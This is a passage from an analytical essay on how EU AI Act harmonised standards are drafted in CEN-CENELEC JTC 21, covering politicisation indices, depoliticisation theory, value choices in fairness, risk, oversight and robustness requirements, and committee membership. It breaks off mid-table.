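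Transfers of authority are at best part of the explanation for politicisation. *Authority transfer or membership conflict?* (Grande and Hutter, 2015) compared 86 national debates about treaty reforms, enlargement and countries' own accession between the early 1970s and the late 2000s. Treaty reforms, which transfer authority to the EU, usually caused more conflict within member states than the admission of new members did. But debates about a country's own accession scored more than 2.5 times as high on politicisation as debates about treaty reforms. Whether the country held a referendum explained over half of the variation in scores, and after controlling for referendums, the effect of accession was no longer statistically significant.

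Standard-setting has no equivalent of a referendum, where people can fight over a public decision. A standard could therefore gain a good deal of authority without much public opposition.

### The Hutter–Grande index

Swen Hutter and Edgar Grande turned the three components into a single number. Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the national electoral arena*, used the index to study election campaigns in five countries, and their 2015 paper gives the formula as:

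politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)

For the 86 debates, the researchers used one quality newspaper per country, such as *Le Monde* or *The Times*. They chose the main formal dates in each debate, such as the start of negotiations or the signing of a treaty, and collected articles from two weeks before each date to one week after it. They broke the articles into "core sentences", each of which links a speaker to an issue or to another actor, and counted only statements by domestic speakers.

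Salience is the average number of relevant articles per day. Actor expansion is the share of statements from outside government, such as from opposition leaders or civil society. Polarisation runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when two camps of about equal strength take completely opposite positions.

Grande and Hutter multiply salience by the sum of actor expansion and polarisation because they hold that people can hardly politicise an issue without debating it in public. That sum is at most 2, so the score can never exceed twice the salience. The average score over the 86 debates was 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Grande and Hutter call a debate politicised if it scores above the average, and exceptionally politicised if it scores above 0.62, which is one standard deviation above the average. The French debate on the Maastricht Treaty had the highest score, 1.87.

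These benchmarks apply only to debates measured in the same way. *Methodological Appendix* (Hutter, 2016) defines salience in election campaigns as the share of all statements on political issues that concern European integration, so a campaign score is not comparable with one from a treaty debate.

The following example is illustrative, and all the values are invented. It compares a fight in the legislature with a dispute in a standards committee:

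| | Legislative fight | Committee dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Polarisation | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Actor expansion | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score | 0.6 × (0.7 + 0.5) = 0.72 | 0.02 × (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.018 |

The committee is more divided than the legislature, but its score is 40 times lower. A salience of 0.02 means one article every 50 days, so a three-week window would usually contain none. Even if polarisation and actor expansion were both at their maximum of 1, the committee dispute would score only 0.04. It would need about 14 times as much coverage to reach the average of 0.26 with its current polarisation and actor expansion.

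Actor expansion also needs a different definition here. Grande and Hutter start from debates that governments dominate and count everyone else as an addition. Most members of a standards committee come from outside government, so by their measure a dispute among company engineers would score close to 1 even if nobody new had joined. The 0.1 in the example is instead the share of statements from people outside the usual circle of standards experts.

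### Depoliticisation and delegation

Depoliticisation moves an issue the other way. British political scientists often use a model from Colin Hay's book *Why We Hate Politics* (2007), which *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* summarises and criticises. For Hay, politics requires both that things could be otherwise and that people can deliberate about them. He sorts issues into four levels, from the least political to the most:

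1. In the realm of necessity, people treat the issue as fate or nature.
2. In the private sphere, individuals, families or companies decide.
3. In the public sphere, people debate the issue outside government.
4. In the governmental sphere, the state deals with it.

Smacking children moves up the politicisation scale when a government takes up a question that parents used to decide at home, while environmental damage moves down when a government leaves it to consumers to buy greener products.

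In *Rethinking Depoliticisation*, Matt Wood distinguishes three forms of depoliticisation. In governmental depoliticisation, ministers hand decisions to technocrats or arm's-length bodies. In societal depoliticisation, the media, interest groups and politicians stop discussing an issue. In discursive depoliticisation, people talk as if there were no choice to make. Each can happen without the others. In one of Wood's examples, governments can leave fertility treatment to an arm's-length body while the public continues to argue about its ethics.

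Harmonised standards involve governmental depoliticisation, because the legislature left the meaning of words like "appropriate" to bodies outside the state. But they fit Hay's scale awkwardly, because private organisations make the decision with little of the debate he associates with the public sphere, and it returns to the governmental sphere when the Commission cites the standard.

Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, name three tactics politicians use to depoliticise decisions. With the institutional tactic, a minister gives a decision to an arm's-length body, such as an independent central bank. With the rule-based tactic, a government commits itself to a rule that limits its discretion, such as a fixed exchange rate. With preference-shaping, politicians persuade people that they have no real choice, for instance because of globalisation.

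The institutional tactic best describes delegation to CEN and CENELEC, but the fit is imperfect because a minister can usually design an agency and appoint its head, whereas national standards bodies nominate the experts in JTC 21. The rule-based tactic fits the period after a standard is cited, when an authority has to start from the presumption of conformity rather than its own view of what is appropriate. Preference-shaping depends on how people describe a decision. A Commissioner who called the standard on bias a purely technical document would be using this tactic, but she could also delegate the same decision while admitting that it involved value judgements.

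*Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* objects that Hay's explanation of depoliticisation relies too much on what voters and politicians believe, and too little on the ideology and power relations behind those beliefs. The objection has some force for AI standards. The EU has used the New Approach since 1985, so the legislature may have delegated these decisions out of habit rather than to avoid a dispute about AI.

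### Lobbying, capture, rivalry and technical disagreement

Several activities in standards committees, including lobbying, look like politicisation but can occur without it. Lobbying means trying to influence a decision on behalf of an interest, and it often works best in private. For example, a software company is lobbying when it sends an engineer to a working group to shorten the list of events that a system must log. The logging requirement becomes politicised only if the company or its opponents take the argument to the public and others join in.

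Regulatory capture is an outcome in which a body meant to constrain an industry comes to serve it. If makers of recruitment software wrote an accuracy test that all their existing products passed, they would have captured the standard and would prefer that nobody noticed.

An attempt at capture can lead to politicisation when people find out about it. In 2007 the Swedish standards body voted on whether Microsoft's Office Open XML document format should become an international standard. Microsoft partner companies joined the committee just before the vote, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners incentives. The Swedish body annulled the result. The next year, opponents demonstrated in Oslo after Norway's standards body backed the format against the wishes of most of its own committee.

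Geopolitical rivalry is competition between states, which may use standards to gain markets or influence. In 2019, for example, the Chinese company Huawei and its partners proposed New IP, a redesign of basic internet protocols, at the International Telecommunication Union, and Western governments opposed it. Diplomats can carry on such a dispute largely among themselves, but it becomes politicised when political parties, companies and citizens take sides in public.

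In an ordinary technical disagreement, people share an aim and more evidence could settle it. Two engineers might disagree about whether 500 test images are enough to show that a camera system works in fog, or whether 5,000 are needed. This disagreement could become political if the larger test cost so much that small companies had to leave the market, and those companies complained publicly.

### Three accounts of what delegation does to conflict

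Researchers disagree about what happens to a conflict once politicians delegate the decision. On one account, delegation settles it. According to *Politicization compared*, the EU scholars Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik hold that EU regulation mainly solves problems of efficiency and coordination and does not redistribute. If everyone gains from a common rule, experts can look for the best one and nobody has a lasting reason to object.

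On another account, delegation hides the conflict without ending it, by making it harder for people to know whom to blame. Burnham (2015), in *Depoliticisation*, describes how those who run the state can gain political control by placing the contested part of governing "at one remove". Wamsley (2024), in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*, explains that governments escape the consequences of unpopular policies by transferring decisions to less visible and less accountable arenas.

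Others argue that delegation postpones the conflict and moves it. In *Politicization compared*, Zürn describes how politicians moved important decisions from parliaments to central banks, courts and international organisations, and political conflict then returned at the national, European and global levels. In *When Democracy Fails*, Flinders and Wood describe a spiral in which politicians distance themselves from the public so that they can still act, the public tries to close the gap, and politicians retreat further. Hay (2014), in *Depoliticisation as process, governance as practice*, argues that the earlier theory of depoliticisation could already explain such countermovements.

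None of these researchers was writing about AI standards, but each account implies something about them:

| Effect of delegation | Inside the committee | Outside the committee | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles the conflict | Objectors come to accept the text | Little dispute, even among people who know what the standard says | The same groups go on objecting |
| Hides the conflict | Objectors stay dissatisfied, and few outsiders learn why | Little coverage, except after leaks or interviews | Comments and drafts, once disclosed, show no serious disagreement |
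| Postpones and moves it | Objectors give up on the committee or wait | The same groups contest the same requirements in the legislature, the courts or a formal objection | No such challenge, even after the rules apply |

Researchers cannot use press coverage to distinguish a settled conflict from a hidden one, because both would receive little coverage. The two differ in what the objectors think afterwards. Silence alone is also poor evidence of a hidden conflict, because by that standard any issue nobody complained about could count as one.

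Evidence that a conflict has moved must show that the same conflict appears in both places. For example, the 2026 amendment of the AI Act postponed the high-risk rules, but a dispute about that delay is different from one about how much bias a recruitment system may have. Few people will challenge a standard before the high-risk rules apply, so a lack of challenges in 2026 is weak evidence that the committee has settled any disputes.

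Different accounts can also be true of different clauses, or of the same clause at different times. For example, a dispute about bias might stay inside the committee until 2027 and reach a court in 2029, after a rejected job applicant sues.

### What newspaper indices miss

An index built on press coverage cannot detect disputes in meetings whose minutes are not published, so a low score does not show that the participants agreed. Grande and Hutter set out to measure politicisation, however, and a dispute that nobody outside the meeting can see is arguably not politicised.

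Some of the design choices would miss parts of a dispute even if it became public. A sample of one general newspaper per country leaves out trade publications and specialist news services, where arguments about standards mainly appear. Counting only domestic speakers would exclude an American company's objections from a German debate, although American companies are among those with the most at stake in the AI Act.

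Multiplying the components also hides what produced a score. Suppose newspapers mention a new standard about once every three days, nearly everyone approves of it, and almost all the statements come from the usual experts. With salience at 0.3, polarisation at 0.05 and actor expansion at 0.01, the score is 0.3 × (0.05 + 0.01) = 0.018, the same as for the bitter committee dispute. Reporting the three values separately and measuring polarisation from evidence other than the press would work better for standards.

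The comments on each draft would be the most direct evidence, if a participant or national body released them. The number of comments alone would be misleading, because one careful reader can submit hundreds of corrections to spelling and numbering.

Successive drafts and the votes of national bodies are easier to obtain, but neither shows who asked for a change. Interviews can fill some of this gap if researchers also speak to people who were satisfied with the outcome, since those who lost an argument may be more eager to talk about it.

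Parliamentary questions, complaints to the European Ombudsman, court cases and formal objections to standards leave public records. These records are the best evidence that a conflict has moved beyond the standards bodies, but they provide little information about conflicts that objectors dropped because they lacked the money or legal standing to continue.

### Is politicising standards desirable?

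Supporters of politicisation see it as a way to hold powerful institutions to account. The Norwegian Institute of International Affairs (NUPI) makes this case for digital standards in *The power of standards in European Union digital governance* (2025), which calls them "technopolitical instruments" that shape authority and power. The report recommends that standards remain open to challenge, that certification have robust oversight and that expertise extend beyond narrow technical circles. Zürn regards politicisation as necessary but not sufficient for making international institutions democratic. *Politicization compared* also cites research by Christian Rauh showing that EU institutions can become more responsive when their decisions are highly politicised.

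The case for politicising AI standard-setting rests on whom a bad standard harms. A job applicant whom a system wrongly rejects had no engineer representing her in the working group and probably never heard of the public enquiry. If journalists and politicians had argued about the permitted error rate, someone might have spoken for her.

The case against politicisation is also strong. Majone and Moravcsik doubt that public dispute improves regulation meant to increase efficiency. The political scientists Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks warn that politicisation makes it harder for governments to compromise, so the EU solves fewer problems and loses further support. A standards committee faces the same danger because it works by consensus. An expert who has defended a threshold in their national press will find it harder to give way, and public pressure may favour clauses that sound protective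 over those that an assessor can test.

A public fight could further delay standards that are already late, and the rejected applicant would wait longer for rules that protect her. Defenders of the system can also argue that the democratic debate took place when the legislature adopted the AI Act, and that the committee is only carrying out the result.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because the legislature never decided what "appropriate" accuracy meant. But publicity would not necessarily help the people with the least influence. Zürn warned in a 2012 article that politicising international institutions may perpetuate the unequal representation of richer and poorer countries. In the EU, large companies and well-funded campaign groups would probably be best able to use a public debate about standards, which is a reason to combine publicity with support for those who cannot afford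 to take part.

The case for public argument over a clause in a standard is much stronger when the clause divides benefits and burdens between people than when it mainly coordinates them. A common file format for system logs is mainly for coordination. Most companies care more about having one format than about which one it is, so a public campaign would add little. A limit on how far error rates may differ between men and women determines who bears the mistakes, and Majone and Moravcsik's defence of expert regulation does not cover that kind of choice.

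## Value choices inside technical requirements

EU institutions defend delegation to standards bodies by arguing that the legislature makes the political decisions and standards supply technical solutions. According to Galvagna, they regard the maximum permitted exposure to a hazard as a political decision that belongs in the law. The EU's law on recreational boats, for example, sets noise limits in decibels. The AI Act sets almost no such limits. If the division between political and technical decisions holds, experts should be able to fill the gaps in the Act without making political decisions.

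Tartaro, in *Artificial Intelligence Standardisation for AI Regulation*, tests this idea with a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. A vague term, such as "hot", has a blurred boundary, so people may disagree about whether it applies to 27°C. A contestable term, such as "fair", also contains a value judgement, so people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether it applies. A committee can settle a merely vague term by picking a sensible cut-off, but settling a contestable one means preferring some people's values to others'. Several of the Act's main requirements depend on the terms "acceptable", "appropriate" and "commensurate", which Tartaro argues are both vague and contestable.

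### Article 9: acceptable risk

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the overall remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who makes that judgement or how much risk is acceptable. It also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, but gives no numerical values for them.

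The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Anyone applying this definition to recruitment software has to decide how severe a wrongful rejection is, and whether a thousand small harms outweigh one grave one. Tartaro, following the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff, sees an acceptable risk as the result of choosing between options rather than a quantity experts could measure.

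His example is a driverless car whose engineers assign numerical weights to passengers' comfort, damage to the car and predicted injuries to other people. A heavy penalty on sharp swerves protects the passengers, but could rule out a manoeuvre that would save a pedestrian. The weights have this effect even if nobody discussed whose safety should come first.

David Filip convenes an international working group on trustworthy AI and took part in JTC 21. He told Galvagna that a committee can work out how to minimise deaths from workplace machinery but not how much intrusion into workers' privacy is acceptable to prevent an injury, a question that more accident statistics would not settle.

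### Whose risk? The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 partly because of how the standard defines "risk". In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be good or bad. In the AI Act, risk always means harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

If a company sells recruitment software that wrongly rejects older applicants more often than younger ones, it risks lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. This risk is small if few applicants ever learn why they were rejected, and insurance can make it smaller, but the applicants still lose the same jobs. A manager could therefore correctly report that the company's risk has fallen, even though the risk that concerns the AI Act has not changed.

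Under ISO/IEC 42001, organisations also assess the consequences of their AI systems for individuals and society. But they weigh those consequences against objectives they have chosen, whereas the Act makes protecting the people affected a condition of selling the system. The Commission's conclusion therefore seems right for Article 17.

Adopting the international standard would also have suited the commercial interests of companies that already followed it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, recommend reusing global clauses wherever possible to spare companies that operate worldwide from conflicting rules. They accept that Europe needs its own text where EU law has no global counterpart.

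The draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management, makes some allowance for organisations that have already implemented ISO/IEC 42001. Smith describes notes in the draft written for them, and an annex maps one standard to the other. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, concluded that most organisations could adapt their systems without rebuilding them.

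### Article 10: bias

Besides "appropriate" measures against bias, Article 10 requires data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The Commission's 2023 request, which Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, quote, asked for procedures to detect and address bias, including "potential for proxy discrimination". This occurs when an innocent-looking feature, such as a postcode, stands in for a characteristic such as ethnicity. (The co-author is Rebecca Schmidt, not the political scientist Vivien Schmidt.)

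To turn these words into a test, a committee would first have to decide which groups to compare. A comparison of men with women may show no gap even if the software works badly for older women. But dividing people into smaller groups makes the results less reliable. The committee would then have to choose a measure of fairness and decide how large a gap to allow.

In this invented example, a program shortlists job applicants from two groups of 1,000. In group A, 500 applicants are suitable, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 200 are suitable, a base rate of 20%. In both groups the program shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants (its true positive rate) and 20% of the unsuitable ones (its false positive rate).

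| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 160 |
| All shortlisted | 500 | 320 |
| Share of those shortlisted who are suitable | 80% | 50% |

The program is fair in the sense that a suitable applicant from either group has an 80% chance of being shortlisted. But it is unfair when measured by precision, the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable, which is 80% for group A and 50% for group B. An employer who notices this may start to distrust every shortlisted applicant from group B, including the 160 who are suitable.

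The general formula is:

precision = (b × t) / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Precision is 0.40 / 0.50 = 80% for group A and 0.16 / 0.32 = 50% for group B. If t and f are the same in both groups, precision is higher in the group with the higher base rate, unless the program never shortlists an unsuitable applicant. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the underlying result in 2017.

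The provider could equalise precision by setting a stricter threshold for group B. If the program then shortlisted 40% of the suitable applicants in that group and 2.5% of the unsuitable ones, it would select 80 suitable people and 20 unsuitable ones, giving a precision of 80%, as in group A. But a suitable applicant from group B would be half as likely to be shortlisted as one from group A, and the program would turn away 120 suitable people from group B, up from 40.

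Better data on group B would reduce the trade-off but not remove it. If the program could then shortlist 80% of the suitable applicants in group B and only 5% of the unsuitable ones, precision would again be 80%, but the false positive rate would be 5% for group B and 20% for the other group.

A suitable applicant from group B has good reason to prefer equal error rates, while an employer who pays for interviews may care more about precision. Someone else might reject both measures because the program shortlists 50% of group A and only 32% of group B, particularly if the employer's idea of a "suitable" applicant reflects past discrimination. The program has to follow some rule, but James Davenport, a British representative in JTC 21, told Galvagna that no UK or EU law specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of each gender, mirror the applicant pool or follow some other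 pattern.

COMPAS is software used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both groups. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) uses the case to show that a seemingly technical formula can contain a choice that lawmakers and judges normally make.

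A second example comes from tests of face recognition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some measures compare the groups with the best and worst results, which makes the score unstable. Others use an average, which can conceal one group's poor results. If five groups are the same size, a system with error rates of 1% in four of them and 11% in the fifth has the same average, 3%, as one with a 3% error rate in all five.

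The type of error also matters, because a false match can lead police to accuse the wrong person, while a false non-match can shut someone out of a building they are entitled to enter. A provider that concentrates on reducing one type of error gives priority to the people harmed by that error.

The committee's early publications left these choices open. Davis and Schmidt found that a technical report on data governance and a technical specification on unwanted bias both avoid directly addressing the nature of bias. Neither document is a harmonised standard. Smith, who worked on an international standard on the subject, told Galvagna that the drafters often discussed fairness but did not define it because its meaning varied too much between cultures.

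### Article 14: human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. A standard would have to specify how much human attention this requires. A recruiter who reviews 300 automated rejections in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The employer and a rejected applicant may disagree about whether that is oversight or only a formality.

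The committee could require a minimum review time, or a trial in which reviewers must catch a given share of planted errors. Or it could require only that the provider consider the matter and document its conclusion. For the same system, Tartaro expects a technology company to argue that audits after the event are enough, and a human rights organisation to want a person involved in every decision. The cost of more careful review could cancel the savings the employer bought the software for.

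The legislature made one choice itself by requiring at least two people to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. No experiment shows that two is the correct number. Legislators chose it when facial recognition was already publicly controversial, so technical complexity alone does not explain why they left other choices open.

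### Article 15: robustness

Article 15 requires systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness and to be as resilient "as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues argue in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) that this means little until someone specifies which aspect of performance must remain stable and which disturbances the system must withstand.

The right technical requirements for an AI system depend on its use. For a filter that selects videos for children, excluding some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through. A shop may accept false alerts from a shoplifter detection system in order to catch most thieves. Protection against deliberate manipulation is crucial for a driverless car but may matter little to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. Medical software may have to work across different scanners and patient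 body sizes.

Much of this is ordinary engineering. People who disagree about how much fog a camera will encounter can measure it. The value choices are mainly which metric to use and how much loss of performance the standard should tolerate. A shop may be happy with a system that produces many false alerts, but customers whom guards wrongly stop would weigh the errors differently.

Developers may also have to trade accuracy against robustness. Tamponi and colleagues cite batch normalisation, a common training technique that improves accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to manipulated inputs. A standard that required high robustness could therefore lead to a system that makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs and fewer on manipulated ones.

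### Are toys and machines different?

A defender of the standards system could reply that every safety standard contains value choices. For example, the European standard for finger paints limits the preservative climbazole to 0.2%. On this view, a committee could also limit the share of melanomas that a diagnostic system may miss.

Tartaro considers a 13.6% error limit for machines that diagnose melanoma, taken from research on how often diagnosis currently goes wrong. He argues that this limit has a different basis from a safe-dose limit in toxicology. Toxicologists share methods for finding a safe dose, and an official scientific committee reviews the evidence. The melanoma limit has no comparable support, and it also assumes that a machine is good enough once it matches human doctors.

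Medical devices are a harder case for Tartaro, because EU law already requires their makers to judge whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". He answers that device makers have detailed international rules for clinical trials and wide professional agreement on the trade-offs, so a standard can record an existing consensus. This is persuasive for now, but it makes the difference between medical devices and AI one of degree, since agreement on how to test diagnostic software could grow in the same way.

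Older product standards also involved value choices. Chiara Giovannini of the consumer organisation ANEC told Galvagna about an international standard on how hot the surfaces of household appliances may get. Industry representatives wanted to keep the existing limits, although ANEC had gathered evidence from burns hospitals that these were unsafe. Giovannini believed they were concerned about the cost of other materials. Even with a harm as easy to understand as a burn, people disagreed about how much to spend on preventing it.

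When legislators set a safety limit themselves, the method of measurement can still affect how strict the limit is in practice and who is protected. EU tobacco law limits the tar and nicotine that cigarettes may emit, and refers to ISO standards for the tests. The testing machine leaves open small holes in the filter that a smoker's fingers and lips cover. Health groups argued in court that the machine therefore understated emissions by a factor of up to 20. In its 2022 judgment, the EU's Court of Justice did not examine whether the method was good enough.

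### Can a standard protect fundamental rights?

Gornet and Maxwell believe that no standard can certify compliance with fundamental rights. A laboratory can test whether a material withstands a given temperature, but whether a system violates someone's rights depends on the context, and a judge may have to decide. They argue that a fairness threshold would permit some discrimination, which is legally unacceptable, and that providers could use it to claim their systems were "fair enough". People might also mistake the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules, for proof that the system respects their rights.

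Under this proposal, standards would still define measures, vocabulary and good practice, but regulators and judges would decide which measure fits a case and what score is acceptable.

Engineers reply that protecting rights requires tests. Bisconti and Galisai write that a risk management requirement found only in law "remains a general principle" until someone breaks it down into tasks, records and checks that others can audit. Without standards, every provider would invent its own proof of compliance, and assessors would struggle to compare them. Courts are a weak substitute because they usually act after the harm. Most rejected applicants, for example, will not suspect the software or find the money to sue.

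Gornet and Maxwell can answer that common measures make systems comparable even without thresholds. Thresholds also need not permit discrimination. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. Officials used this threshold to decide where to look, but smaller gaps could still be unlawful. In the recruitment example, the lower selection rate of 32% is only 64% of the higher rate of 50%, so the program would have attracted scrutiny.

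A harmonised standard is less suited to setting a threshold meant to trigger an investigation. Once the Commission cites the standard, a provider that stays within the threshold gains a presumption of conformity, which could protect it from investigation.

Bisconti and Galisai want general AI standards to specify methods and evidence but leave thresholds to sector-specific profiles, since a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Tamponi and colleagues propose a similar layered structure, with a shared repository to which providers could add new tests.

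Sector profiles would work best where professionals already agree on benchmarks, as in parts of medicine. In recruitment, employers and applicants don't agree on any, and the committee writing the profile would still have to choose between measures of fairness.

**Three pathways.** Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt (2024), in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default*, set out the options for a standards body that meets a hard question of values:

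- It can answer the question itself, although it lacks the democratic legitimacy to do so.
- It can follow whatever consensus already exists. They warn that this may create a false sense of safety and leave unresolved questions to developers and users.
- It can require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum tests, documentation and public reporting, so that people with a better claim to decide have the information they need.

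They favour disclosure, and Gornet and Maxwell support a similar approach. In the recruitment example, the provider would publish error rates and precision for both groups, and an employer could discuss them with its staff representatives before buying the program. But applicants do not choose the software, and an employer may read the figures and still pick the program that suits its budget. Disclosure therefore helps applicants only if someone who represents them can act on it.

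Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, is more hopeful that standards can support fundamental rights. The Act requires providers to deal with risks to these rights, and she argues that a standard that ignored them would leave providers without guidance. Courts decide rights cases one at a time, but companies need to know in advance what to do. A standard could explain which rights a recruitment system may affect, what limits those rights have and how to assess the effects.

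Ho-Dac accepts the usual objections about private drafting, industry dominance and paid access, but argues that they are reasons to reform the system and that involving fundamental rights could add to the pressure for reform. Her argument depends on reform arriving before the standards take effect, because otherwise companies will have learned about rights from a process she considers flawed.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ho-Dac agrees with Gornet and Maxwell that the law, not a standard, should determine how much infringement of a right is acceptable. All three would welcome a standard on how providers can measure bias, and would oppose one that set a 10% gap as acceptable. They differ mainly on whether the guidance is worth the risk that people will mistake it for a guarantee.

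### Why drafters prefer processes to thresholds

Many drafters in JTC 21 think they should not set limits. Ansgar Koene, a British representative, told Galvagna that experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define society's norms. The drafters concentrated on procedures and documentation so that public authorities could check systems against official thresholds, but the legislature had set almost none.

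There are also practical reasons. An accuracy threshold that suited exam grading would make little sense for border control, and a general standard has to cover both. Research on bias is unsettled, so a numerical threshold could soon be out of date. Consensus is also easier to reach on a required step than on a result that some companies would fail to achieve. Davis and Schmidt warn that a standard may be too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

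The Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and for requirements on the product's design and properties, not on the provider's competence or resources. A clause requiring providers to choose and justify a fairness measure fits these criteria badly. The Commission found problems with the level of detail when it reviewed the drafts in February 2025.

The drafts may have become more definite since Galvagna's interviews, but in November 2025 Tamponi and colleagues judged that the planned standards still lacked the detail providers need to assess robustness.

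Suppose the standard on bias required each provider to select suitable fairness measures, set its own acceptance criteria and record its reasons. A trade union could accept this because it creates a record, and a software company could accept it because it leaves the company free to choose. The committee would reach consensus even though the union and the company still disagreed about what counts as fair. One provider could then design its recruitment program for equal error rates and another for equal precision, and both would comply.

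This moves the decision to the provider, which faces even less public scrutiny than a standards committee. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, without a public enquiry or a vote. Gornet and Maxwell expect companies to display the measure that makes their system look fair and leave out the others. If a standard listed that measure, the company's choice would look more legitimate.

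Tartaro argues that where the law requires an outside assessor, the assessor will have to make the value judgements that the standard avoided. The assessor may also check little more than the paperwork. Between 2001 and 2010, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with substandard silicone. The assessor had certified them on the basis of documents and had no legal duty to test the implants.

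If the Commission cited a standard of this kind for Article 10, any provider that completed the process would benefit from the presumption of conformity, whichever measure it had chosen. The committee would have declined to choose between claims of fairness, but the provider's preferred claim would still gain a legal advantage.

Process requirements can still be better than a bad threshold. A provider knows more than a general committee about where customers will use its system, and a court can examine a written explanation. Tartaro would build on this by requiring a "compliance case" setting out the options the provider considered, the values in conflict, the gaps in its evidence and its reasons for the final choice. He admits that authorities would need far more time to judge such an argument than to check a number, and might disagree with one another, but he thinks regulating AI properly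 requires accepting this.

A compliance case would form part of the technical documentation, which authorities can demand but the public cannot. The Act generally entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not to the provider's reasons for choosing equal precision over equal error rates, so she may never learn that the provider made a choice she could contest.

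## Who takes part in drafting the AI standards

A standard that lets each provider choose its own fairness measure suits the makers of recruitment software better than the applicants the software rejects. Critics of JTC 21 say such results arise because technology companies dominate its membership. Two counts from early 2025 conflict on whether industry has a majority, and neither was limited to the people who do the drafting.

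### How experts join

Most experts join the drafting through their national standards body, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. An engineer at a French software company, for example, would join AFNOR's AI committee, usually for an annual fee that her employer pays, and then ask to follow the European working groups that interest her. Gornet (2025) describes this route from experience in her doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*. She joined AFNOR in January 2023 and began attending the JTC 21 working group on foundational and societal aspects that June. Academics and experts from small businesses are exempt from the fee, though some had trouble getting the exemption.

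National bodies rarely select among the people who want to take part. One of Gornet's interviewees said he would take anybody who wanted to come, because entire areas had no expert from his country. Another had met people who joined a group on language processing to find out what language processing was. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, and experts don't have to be citizens of the country they represent.

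In the working groups, experts propose wording and comment on each other's proposals. A convenor chairs the discussion and an editor compiles the text. Every few months, the national delegations meet for about three days to decide larger matters, such as whether to start a new standard. The head of each delegation must present the position its national committee agreed beforehand.

Trade unions, consumer groups and some other associations can join working groups directly as partner organisations. They take part in the discussion but cannot vote, as staff of the consumer organisation ANEC explain in the European AI Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*.

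The standards bodies do not pay participants. The head of a small company told Gornet that he spent about 300 hours a year on one working group, and others reported workloads ranging from two hours a week to a full-time job. Someone from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

### What consensus means and who votes

Consensus does not require unanimity, so a working group can go ahead despite some objections. Under the definition that the European bodies share with the international bodies ISO and IEC, sustained opposition prevents consensus only if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. Participants must also try to reconcile conflicting arguments. The definition does not specify which interests are important or how long an objection must last, so the convenor has to judge both.

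The experts Gornet interviewed had their own rules of thumb for how much support was enough. One thought that about 70% of countries had to support a project, and that opponents had to give good reasons. Gornet found that the threshold depended heavily on the decision and its context.

A trade union might want the standard on human oversight to require a minimum time for reviewing each rejected job application. If four large companies object at every meeting, the convenor will probably find no consensus, and the clause stays out. If the companies instead propose that each provider set its own review time and only the union objects, the convenor may decide that one organisation's opposition is not enough to prevent consensus. The union could keep objecting, but it would have to keep sending someone to the meetings. Consensus therefore most protects participants who have the resources to keep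 objecting and those who would be content with no clause.

The national bodies vote on the finished draft. CEN and CENELEC weight the votes by country, and the rules are so complicated that the two organisations provide a tool to calculate the result. Seven of the 34 voting countries, including the United Kingdom, are outside the EU. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes heated debates among the experts over working methods and participation as the deadline approached.

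### Two counts and a third

In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55% of the JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies. Two months later, the committee's task group on inclusiveness sent the experts a questionnaire. According to the European Commission, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Gornet compiled a third set of figures from the membership list of one working group.

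| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire | Gornet |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | 143 people linked to JTC 21 online | Experts who replied | 218 people registered in one working group |
| Source of affiliations | Mostly LinkedIn | The experts' own answers | Searches for each person on the list |
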